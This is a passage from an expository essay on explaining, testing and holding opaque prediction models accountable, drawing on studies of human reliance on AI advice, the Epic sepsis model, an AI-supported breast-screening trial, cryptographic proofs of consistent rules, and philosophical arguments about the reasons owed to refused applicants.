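People who use explanations to find faults argue instead that a partial and occasionally wrong account can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and correctly classified 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the program was right only 57.3% of the time.

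Online workers then saw LIME's explanations for ten posts at a time and chose which words the program should ignore. The workers were not experts in machine learning and had never seen the web pages. In three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, they removed about 200 words, and the retrained programs did much better on the web pages.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately built a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the students trusted the program and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment was small and the program's fault was easy to recognise, but the change was large.

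Mistakes in an explanation do less harm in this kind of work because an engineer can check each suspicion, for instance by removing a word, retraining the program and measuring the result. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that partial insights can help researchers rule out hypotheses about why a model fails and design a solution. It cites work from 2017 that found mislabeled training examples by tracing predictions back to the examples that most influenced them. The paper also concedes that most research of this kind has had little practical effect. Even at a 2025 workshop on making such research more useful, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained about a lack of practical use.

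Oh and Jin similarly accept that an explanation can suggest hypotheses, provided that scientists can test them or have independent reasons to take them seriously. A loan officer who copies an explanation into a refusal letter does not test it, so Rudin's objection is much stronger in that case.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

Many researchers hope that explanations will help people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Early experiments seemed to support this, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the model alone had been more accurate than the people it helped. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with a model's answers and explanations. The model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done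 better if they had accepted all its answers without reading anything.

In such experiments, an explanation can improve results just by making people follow the model more often, even if the explanation has no useful content. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an explanation leads staff to follow it 10 percentage points more often, whether or not it is right. They will get eight more cases right and two more wrong, a net gain of six.

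Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which people and the model were about equally good, and tested 1,626 people. In judging whether beer reviews were positive, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time, not a significant difference. Explanations also brought no significant gain on book reviews or law school admission questions. Overall, they made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct. Book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because the model's mistakes there were obvious enough to make people more careful.

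One reason may be that people don't read explanations closely. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The 283 participants in the analysis made a first choice, saw advice that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the advice's. When the advice contradicted their first choice, they switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

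Written explanations were persuasive, but did little to help people with no experience of AI tell right advice from wrong. These participants switched to the advised answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. One explanation contained a deliberately hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. The advice agreed with what they had already chosen, so they had little reason to read on. This makes explanations a weak safeguard against mistakes that people and models share.

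*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports a related study that used the same task with 298 people, about half of whom seem to have been in the earlier analysis too. Explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong advice. People who had to make their own choice before they saw the advice accepted wrong advice more often, although some earlier studies had suggested that this would make them more critical. The correlation between how much people said they trusted the program and how often they agreed with it was only 0.25, so stated trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in behaviour. A lender that surveys its staff about trust will therefore learn little about whether they follow its model.

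Language models can now write fluent explanations, but these don't seem to have solved the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict strangers' incomes or students' results with help from GPT-4o. Neutrally worded explanations made people follow the model more often, but no style of explanation made them more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement came from cases in which the model was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing a model's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although they had become more confident.

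In the two comparisons in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overruled wrong advice. The improvement came from people agreeing more often when the advice was right, which is useful if the advice is usually right. They overruled wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

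How people use an explanation may matter as much as whether they get one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used a model's explanations tended to report relying on the model more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. Some participants spotted mistakes by reading the explanations. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples seemed to make predictions easier to understand, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice. Most of these experiments used online volunteers with little at stake, so doctors or loan officers may behave differently.

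### Trust that rises and trust that is deserved

A model deserves trust to the extent that it is reliable. If a model is right half the time and an explanation makes people trust it more, they are worse informed than before. Experiments that measure only trust can't detect this.

In a study of trust in courts, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource. They told some participants how the AI worked in general, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave the rest no explanation. On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell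 from 5.26 to 4.46 with the general explanation and to 4.33 with the specific one. Participants felt more respected by the court when it explained itself, and this feeling accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

The general explanation reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the specific one, even though it contained nothing about participants' own cases and so could not have helped them judge whether the rulings were correct. Courts have good reasons to treat people with respect, and fewer appeals would save everyone time if the rulings were right. But if explanations discourage people with good grounds for appeal as much as people without them, more wrong rulings will stand. The researchers could test this by giving participants explanations of both sound and faulty recommendations. If the trust is deserved, the explanations should make people less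 likely to appeal against only the sound ones.

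## Testing a pattern that nobody understands

People can learn a lot about whether to trust a pattern without understanding how it works. They can check whether it arose by chance, how often it is right about new cases, whether it stays right once they start using it, and whether using it improves outcomes. A pattern can pass one of these checks and fail another. For instance, the pneumonia network did well on held-out records, but doctors who relied on it would have sent patients with asthma home.

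### Patterns that arise by chance

A shop that sells 1,000 products has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs that customers might tend to buy together. Suppose an analyst tests every pair with a method that gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time. Even if no two products are really connected, about 500 pairs will seem to be. Each of these pairs is easy to understand, and a manager could probably think of a reason for many of them, so reading them is a poor way to find the false ones.

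The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false pair below 5%, the analyst accepts a pair only if chance would produce such a strong result at most about once in ten million tries (0.05 / 499,500). This stricter test misses more real connections. Suppose two products each appear in 2% of 100,000 baskets, so about 40 baskets would contain both by chance. The original test flags the pair if at least about 61 baskets contain both, while the corrected test requires about 77. If a real connection raises the expected number to 65, the original test will usually find it, but the corrected one usually won't.

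In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient method, which limits the share of false patterns among those the analyst keeps. Suppose 200 of the 499,500 pairs have results so strong that chance would produce them less than once in 25,000 tries. Chance should account for about 20 such results, so the analyst can keep all 200 and expect about 10% of them to be false, which is probably acceptable for rearranging shelves.

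The analyst can also retest the original 500 pairs on next month's baskets. If none of the connections is real, each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of passing again, so most likely none will. Grosso and colleagues warn physicists that a pattern will look too significant if they test it on the same data that suggested it. They say that AI agents running physics analyses should tune their methods only on simulated data and save the real data for the final test.

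Data no longer provide a fresh test once an analyst has used them to choose between patterns. If an analyst tries 1,000 models that predict coin tosses at random on the same 1,000 held-out tosses, the best model will probably be right about 55% of the time. Anyone judging that result needs to know about the other 999 models, which the analyst can easily leave out of a report.

These methods don't show why a connection exists. Customers may buy two products together only because the products are next to each other on the shelf, and stop when the shop moves one of them.

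### What 3,000 correct answers show

An algorithm that trains a neural network doesn't work through a list of separate patterns, so analysts have no simple number of tests to correct for. They can instead test the finished model on held-out cases. Suppose it gets 3,000 of them right and none wrong. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

When p is 0.1%, this comes to about 5%. A model with an error rate of 0.1% or more would have had at most about a 5% chance of doing this well, so the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works, so it is equally valid for a network with a billion weights and a three-line rule.

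The limit may still be too high for some uses. The European bank's fraud filter scores 4.2 million payments a day, so an error rate of 0.1% would mean 4,200 mistakes daily. To show that a model is wrong less than once in a million cases, an analyst would need about three million cases without a mistake. A single mistake in 3,000 cases raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases are an independent, random sample of the cases the model will be used on. Ten X-rays from each of 300 patients are weaker evidence than one from each of 3,000, and results from 3,000 patients at one hospital may not show how well the model will work at another. Somebody also has to know the right answer to every test case. If the recorded answers are consistently wrong in the same way, a model that has learned the same mistake will get a perfect score.

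### Testing groups separately

Small groups are harder to test. If a group makes up 2% of the 3,000 cases, the test includes only 60 of its members. If all 60 answers are correct, the analyst can conclude only that the error rate for the group is probably below 5%, which is about 50 times the 0.1% limit for everyone. To get the same limit for the group, the analyst would need 3,000 cases from that group alone.

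When an analyst tests many groups, differences can again appear by chance. If a model works equally well for 20 groups and the analyst tests each with a 5% false-alarm rate, one group on average will seem to differ from the rest. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) corrected for multiple comparisons when it tested an AI program on 115,973 cases from five screening services. The program found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first radiologist to read each mammogram, and it did well at all five services. It also recalled more women for further tests, 6.5% compared with 5.5%.

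A lender can test how its model treats a group only if it records who belongs to that group. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, point out that a model may infer someone's age or sex from what they buy, so leaving these facts out of the inputs doesn't stop the model from using them. They recommend letting developers collect such facts solely to check the model. They add that some kinds of discrimination show up only in statistics about many decisions. Testing is more useful for detecting these kinds than an explanation of any one decision.

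### A sepsis model that did worse outside the company

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases an algorithm learned a pattern from and the cases people use it on, and it can make a model much less reliable. A neural network for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs, scored 0.84 on American intensive-care records and 0.67 on records from Berlin, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

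The best-known failure of this kind involves a model that Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released in 2018 to warn doctors about sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but when University of Michigan researchers checked the model against 38,455 stays at their own hospital, it scored 0.63.

The model gave warnings in 18% of the stays, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had it. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely treatment, so it added little to what doctors noticed themselves.

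Part of the difference came from how Epic defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and counted the illness as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Testing the model on more held-out records labelled in the same way could not have revealed the problem. The Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was correct by its own definition, but thought the definition was not useful to hospitals or patients.

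The model also used antibiotics as one of its inputs, but a doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection. A doctor could have spotted this fault in a list of the inputs. The model was a type of logistic regression, which is simple enough for people to follow, but hospitals could not inspect it, mainly because it was Epic's property.

The Epic sepsis model's reliability varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests with scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common.

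Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company changed its definition of sepsis to match the international one, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version uses boosted trees, which are harder to follow than a logistic regression, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new one scored higher at all four. The less comprehensible model was more reliable here, though the better definition and the local tuning probably account for much of the improvement.

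The new version gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital has to choose the score at which it warns doctors. Wong and colleagues worked out what threshold would catch 60% of the sepsis cases at each site:

| Health system | Ranking score | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
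| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. A hospital can find the right threshold without understanding the trees, but it needs data from its own patients. The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases had this problem, and the study left them out.

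Hospitals kept using the old version after it did badly in outside tests. Epic reported that in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it and 95 used the new one.

### Watching a model after people start using it

A model that passed its tests can become less reliable later. The quickest check is to compare its current inputs with earlier ones. A hospital would soon notice if the average recorded temperature jumped from 37 to 98 because a new machine measured in Fahrenheit. But the inputs can look the same while what they predict changes. If hospitals stopped sending pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, only the deaths would show that the model was now wrong.

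Comparing predictions with outcomes catches this, but it can take a long time. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 2% to 3%. A hospital that checks 100 cases a month will see about three mistakes instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. One that checks 5,000 will see about 150 instead of 100, and chance rarely moves that figure by more than 20. A small hospital could therefore use a worsening model for years without being able to prove the decline.

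Acting on a model can also make it harder to test. A lender can see which of the applicants it approved default, but it never finds out whether those it refused would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

Sepsis warnings can look less accurate or more accurate than they are. If a warning leads a doctor to treat an infection before it becomes sepsis, the warning will look like a false alarm. But a warning may also lead doctors to order more antibiotics and laboratory cultures. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis counts those orders as signs of infection, so extra orders could make a wrong warning look right. They thought this probably hadn't distorted their results much, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already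 been getting warnings from the old one.

A hospital can avoid these problems by running a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to doctors. Wong and colleagues thought it would be ideal to test both versions silently at the same time, but the hospitals relied on the warnings and couldn't switch them off.

### Trying the model on people at random

Even a very reliable model may not help anyone. Doctors may ignore its warnings or already know what it predicts. To find out whether acting on a model leads to better results, researchers can use it for a randomly chosen group of people and compare their results with those of the rest.

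*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, with the program marking suspicious areas for them. Like other programs that learn from images, it is opaque, and the radiologists did not need to know how it arrived at a score.

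| | With the program | Without the program |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 80.5% and 73.8%. The program also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

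The researchers mainly wanted to check that the program did not lead to more cancers between screenings, and they had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. They found 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the program passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) states that the program reduces these cancers by 12%, but the evidence does not establish a reduction, since the true effect could be zero.

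Screening with the program found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Without the program, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have come to light more than two years later, or perhaps never. Finding them early is valuable if they are dangerous but leads to unnecessary treatment if they are harmless. The researchers want to follow the women through further rounds of screening, which should help show how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

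The trial is still strong evidence that people can sometimes do better by acting on a pattern that nobody understands. Unlike the tests of the pneumonia network, it measured the results of acting on the program's scores. It doesn't show that the program could work alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It covered only one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI program, and the radiologists were fairly experienced. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the program worked equally well for women of different racial and ethnic groups.

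Trials are also slow. The first women joined this one in April 2021, and the full results came out in January 2026. A developer could have retrained a program several times in that period. The lead researcher, Kristina Lång, wants screening programmes to keep monitoring AI tools after they introduce them.

A hospital can learn from Wong and colleagues' study of the new sepsis model how often its warnings are right, but the study was not designed to measure whether fewer patients die because of them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think statistical evidence works best when people can say exactly which outcomes they want and can accept some bad outcomes while they gather the evidence. Breast screening meets these conditions fairly well, but a new emergency treatment meets them less well because some patients may die before anyone has enough results.

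### Proving that everyone got the same rule

A trial can show that a lender's model works, but a refused applicant may still wonder whether the lender used that model to decide her case. An employee could have overruled it, or the lender could have quietly switched to another. She wants to check whether the lender announced a set of rules and applied them consistently, a property that *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) calls procedural regularity.

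Publishing the program's code would not settle the matter. The applicant still couldn't tell whether the lender had run it on her application, and the code of a learning program shows only how it learns, not the rule it found in the data. Publication can also do harm. If a tax office disclosed how it chooses whom to audit, people could use the rule to cheat. Kroll and colleagues recommend two methods from cryptography that avoid these problems. A lender could use them like this:

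1. Before it decides any applications, the lender runs its model's file, along with a secret random number, through a function that returns a short string of characters. It publishes the string, which is called a commitment.
2. For each application, it makes another commitment to the applicant's facts and gives her a copy.
3. With each decision, it supplies a proof that the committed model, applied to the committed facts, gives that result.
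4. The applicant or a regulator runs a short program to check the proof.

Nobody can learn anything useful about the model from the string, but changing a single weight would change the string completely, and nobody can find another file that produces the same string in any practical amount of time. If the lender swaps models afterwards, someone can therefore detect it.

The proof in the third step is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, and her colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. Anna then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical and they repeated this 20 times, she would have about a one in a million chance of being right every time. After 20 correct answers he can be confident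 that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red. Cryptographers can do something similar for a long calculation, so people can check that a lender did it correctly without seeing the model. For a large model, making the proof can take much more computing than making the prediction.

Kroll and colleagues suggest redesigning the US diversity visa lottery with such methods, so that people could check that officials followed the announced rules. They also want to prove facts about the rules themselves, for example that a lender's model does not take race into account. Balkinization's *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a legal blog post about the proposal, calls such facts invariants because they hold for every possible input. But even if race is proven not to be an input, the model might still infer it from an applicant's address.

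Procedural regularity does not make a rule good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. A bank that refused everyone born on a Tuesday could prove that it had treated all of them alike. Such a proof also doesn't show that the data were accurate. When Equifax's server used the wrong date, a proof would have shown that its scoring models had correctly processed the wrong details.

### Why mathematicians can accept proofs they haven't followed

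Mathematicians can establish that a result is right even if few people follow the argument for it. They or an AI program can write a proof in the language of Lean, a program introduced in 2013 that checks whether each step follows from the ones before it. Freer and Subramanian explain in *Lean* (2026) that a small, trusted core of the program does the checking, so the proof can come from a source that nobody trusts. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where researchers can't personally check everything they rely on.

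This has become more important as AI programs produce proofs faster than people can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI released new results by one of its internal models in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. There were 722 papers, and about 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from Xena, a project for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

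People still have to understand what a checked proof proves. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mastodon, Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and finds that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra posed in 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the paper, so the code does not confirm the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A mathematician can find such a mismatch by comparing the two statements, which may be a few lines each, without reading a proof that runs to thousands of lines.

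Mathematicians can rely on the proof checker Lean because a theorem follows from its axioms and definitions alone. No such program can certify that a patient will survive at home or that a borrower will repay, because those outcomes depend on facts about the world that can't be derived from axioms. Grosso and colleagues draw the same contrast between mathematics and physics. An AI agent can try bold ideas in mathematics because a checker will catch its failures, but physicists can judge only how likely an analysis of experimental data is to be correct, and they often learn whether it was correct only in hindsight.

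A proof can show, for example, that a model's predicted risk of default never falls when an applicant has missed more payments, but not that people who miss payments are more likely to default. Lean could also check the calculation that turns 3,000 correct answers into an error rate below 0.1%. The calculation assumes that future patients will resemble the 3,000 in the test, and a hospital can only find out whether they do by continuing to check.

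## Reasons owed to the people affected, and who is answerable

A lender can test its model on years of past loans, prove that it applied the same model to everyone, and still have nothing to tell an applicant except that the model refused her. Some philosophers think the lender would then be treating her wrongly, even if the model is as reliable as the tests suggest. Their argument has these steps:

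1. An institution that makes a decision with serious consequences for someone owes her reasons she can use, for example to correct a mistake or to do better next time.
2. Nobody can get such reasons from an opaque pattern.
3. So an institution that acts on an opaque pattern, and has no reasons from elsewhere, withholds something it owes her.

The case for giving reasons to the people affected does not depend on how often the pattern is right. If a model is right about 95% of applicants, the lender has good grounds for using it, but a refused applicant wants to know whether she is one of the other 5%. It is less clear that the lender must understand the pattern before acting on it, since it can produce explanations afterwards. Whether that is enough depends largely on whether people can use those explanations.

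### Speaking up for oneself

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh published an influential defence of the first step in 2022. People can't easily avoid dealing with employers, banks and government offices, which have far more power than they do. Vredenburgh argues that this gives them a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests to those who make decisions about them. They need to know the rules beforehand so they can plan, and afterwards how the institution applied the rules so they can object to mistakes.

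One of her examples, which Huang and Grote (2026) discuss in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, is Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skill service jobs. The employers' screening algorithm used the results of personality tests, on which people with certain mental health conditions tend to do badly. Behm had bipolar disorder, but reports from his previous jobs showed that it had not affected his work. His case led to a discrimination lawsuit. If he had known only that the employers had turned him down, he would have had no basis for challenging the decision.

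People can use the reasons for a decision to get a different one next time, which researchers call recourse, or to contest the decision already made. Suppose an employer's model rejects an applicant, and the employer tells her that one more internship would have got her an interview. This helps her with recourse, but it presupposes that the rejection was correct and that she is the one who should change. To contest the rejection, she needs grounds for saying that the employer should change it. If the employer discriminated against her, she could spend a summer following the advice while the discrimination remains in place.

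*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* similarly treats opaque decisions as a threat to people's autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. On both accounts, a person loses something even if the decision about her is correct, because she can't tell how to respond to it.

### Public power

In his 2024 version of the argument, Seth Lazar says that governments and others who hold power over people must use it legitimately and with proper authority, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether they do. Officials therefore owe explanations to the whole public, including people the decisions don't affect. They would owe these explanations even if everyone directly affected were content or too busy to ask.

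The legal scholar Tal Zarsky examined government prediction in *Transparent Predictions* (2013), mainly in tax collection and law enforcement. The US tax service uses data mining to choose people for possible audits, as John Danaher explains in *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)*, an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. Zarsky identified several reasons for openness about such methods: it can make government more efficient, let outsiders help find mistakes, and protect privacy and autonomy. The privacy reason, which Danaher calls the "notice argument", is that people can control their personal information only if they know when someone is using it against them.

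In earlier work, Zarsky considered what an official could tell a person singled out by a model whose workings nobody could put into words. At most, the official could say that the algorithm selected her based on previous cases. That would be just as true of everyone else it selected, including anyone selected because of a typing error, so it would not help her show that she should not have been singled out.

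Coglianese and Lehr (2018) are more optimistic, arguing in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that governments can use machine learning and still meet legal and public demands for transparency, partly because technical advances will make algorithms easier to explain. Researchers have since developed more ways to explain models. But the most accurate models for ordinary records have also become much harder to follow, so officials who want the best predictions may be no closer to being able to give reasons.

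### Which decisions need reasons, and from whom

The duty to give reasons doesn't cover harmless uses such as sorting post. Tax audits are a harder case, since an audit takes up an honest taxpayer's time and worries her but usually doesn't increase her tax. It seems reasonable for the tax office to owe her less explanation for auditing her than for demanding money, and perhaps to give it only after the audit is over.

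Critics of a right to explanation also object that it holds algorithms to a higher standard than most institutions face today. Employers routinely reject people without saying why. But if Vredenburgh is right about self-advocacy, this is a reason to expect more of employers. Katherine Strandburg, a law professor at New York University, points out in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) that other institutions already have to give reasons, in large part because human minds are opaque. People are prone to bias and error, and requiring them to state their reasons lets others check those reasons against the facts and the rules.

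A more serious objection is that institutions could give reasons for using a system instead of reasons for each output. A lender could publish what its model predicts, which facts it uses and how well it did in tests, and independent experts could check this. Most people accept medicines on similar terms. Huang and Grote agree that experts should establish whether a model is reliable, since refused applicants would struggle to do so themselves, but they think stopping there would leave individuals with no part to play. Behm's case supports their view. An expert who studied the average accuracy of the personality test would not have known about his illness or his good job reports. Behm knew about both, but he needed to be told that the test had counted against him.

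### Disclosure and gaming

If people know how a model works, some will change their behaviour to get a better result without becoming safer, more honest or better qualified. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) gives the example of tax evaders who learn that certain occupations and large gifts to charity attract attention. They can leave out their occupation and stop giving to charity, which makes the model less accurate and leaves charities with less money.

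Disclosure can also improve behaviour. De Laat compares predictive models with websites that rank hotels by guests' reviews. When hotel owners find out that cleanliness counts, they clean the rooms, and guests are better off. Clean rooms are part of what makes a hotel good, whereas charitable gifts are only correlated with tax evasion. By the same reasoning, a lender risks little by telling people that large debts count against them, because people who pay off their debts usually become safer borrowers. Disclosure is riskier if the lender's model counts credit card use against people, since they can simply stop using the card.

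Gaming a model is also harder for some people than for others. Nobody can change their age to get a better score, and few people can change their address. Huang and Grote warn that privileged people find it easier to adapt, so full disclosure could increase inequality over time. Publishing a model may also stigmatise a group. If a government announced that membership of a religious minority raised a person's risk score, other citizens might start to distrust the whole minority.

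De Laat first held that everyone should see everything, but gave this up, partly because publishing the training data would expose private information and companies would resist giving up trade secrets. De Laat concluded that only oversight bodies should have full access to the data and the model, while people affected by a decision should get a full explanation of it. An explanation of one person's decision gives that person only limited help in gaming the system. De Laat also wanted developers to prefer comprehensible models, even if that meant losing some accuracy, because otherwise the overseers could check little beyond the error rate.

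This is a sensible compromise for a tax office, whose model would stop working if everyone could read it. It fits less well with Lazar's argument, because the public would have to trust the overseers' assurance that the office uses its power properly. It would help if the overseers published their findings and the office disclosed everything that people couldn't use to evade tax, such as how often its selections turn out to be justified.

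### A refused loan

Suppose the lender does explain its refusal. The applicant from the earlier example had a low income and two missed payments on her record. The model estimated her risk of default at 34%, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. Now suppose the missed payments belong to another customer with the same name. With the correct record, the model would have estimated her risk at 16%, and she would have got the loan.

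The lender could tell her that she would have got the loan with a typical income. She might then spend a year looking for a better-paid job while the mistake stayed in her file. If the lender instead told her that she would have got the loan with no missed payments, she would see the mistake at once. Both statements describe the model correctly, so a requirement to give "an explanation" would let the lender choose either.

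Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a woman called Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. They conclude that the bank should show her the information it holds about her and ask whether it is correct. This would reveal any mistake she can recognise, whereas a counterfactual reveals a mistake only if it happens to mention the incorrect detail.

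Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define more exactly what it means for such a decision to be wrong. Put in terms of the risk of default, let x be the true facts about the applicant, and let r(x) be the share of people with those facts who default. By the lender's own standard, it should approve her if

r(x) ≤ 20%.

But the lender has only its records, x̃, and its model's estimate of the risk, r̂. In practice it approves her if

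r̂(x̃) ≤ 20%.

The two tests can disagree because the records are wrong, as in this example, or because the model is wrong. A decision can also be wrong in another sense, if the lender refuses someone who would have repaid. Nobody can observe that when the lender decides, and even a borrower with all the evidence against them may win the lottery and repay.

### Why an account of the model is not enough

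Freiesleben and colleagues then ask whether common explanation methods can show that a refusal was wrong. In one test, they trained a decision tree on a well-known set of 1,000 German loans, 700 of which were good. They let the tree grow without limit, and it was right about only 68% of test cases, slightly worse than approving everybody. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382.

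This looks absurd, because asking for more money should not make anyone a better risk. The applicant might reasonably argue that two loans so close in size deserve the same answer, so the tree must be wrong about at least one of them. But the lender could accept her argument and reply that the tree was wrong about the larger loan and should have refused both.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for three kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and the weights that LIME gives to each fact. Even if a person's intuition about how lending should work is correct, an explanation that conflicts with it shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case, as most models do. Intuitions can also be wrong. For example, a lender has a good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently if only the older one can legally sign a contract.

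The explanation still has some value to her. Huang and Grote distinguish between evidence strong enough to start a review and evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. A tree that favors larger loans should probably be enough to make a lender review its decision, even though the applicant can't yet prove that the lender owes her the money.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. The simplest is proof of an error in the records, with a chance to rerun the model on the corrected facts. If the applicant proves that the missed payments are not hers, and the model would then approve her, the lender can defend its refusal only by arguing that its own model is wrong.

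The lender could also tell her what equally good models would have decided. Suppose it trains 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting numbers, and 40 would approve her while 60 would refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 40% chance of picking a wrong one. The 24-year-old whom equally accurate rule lists classified differently could have made the same complaint.

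This calculation assumes that the records are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model. The figure is always the smaller of the two shares, so it can't rise above 50% or show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. It is a strong reason for a person to review the case, but not a reason to approve everyone the models disagree about.

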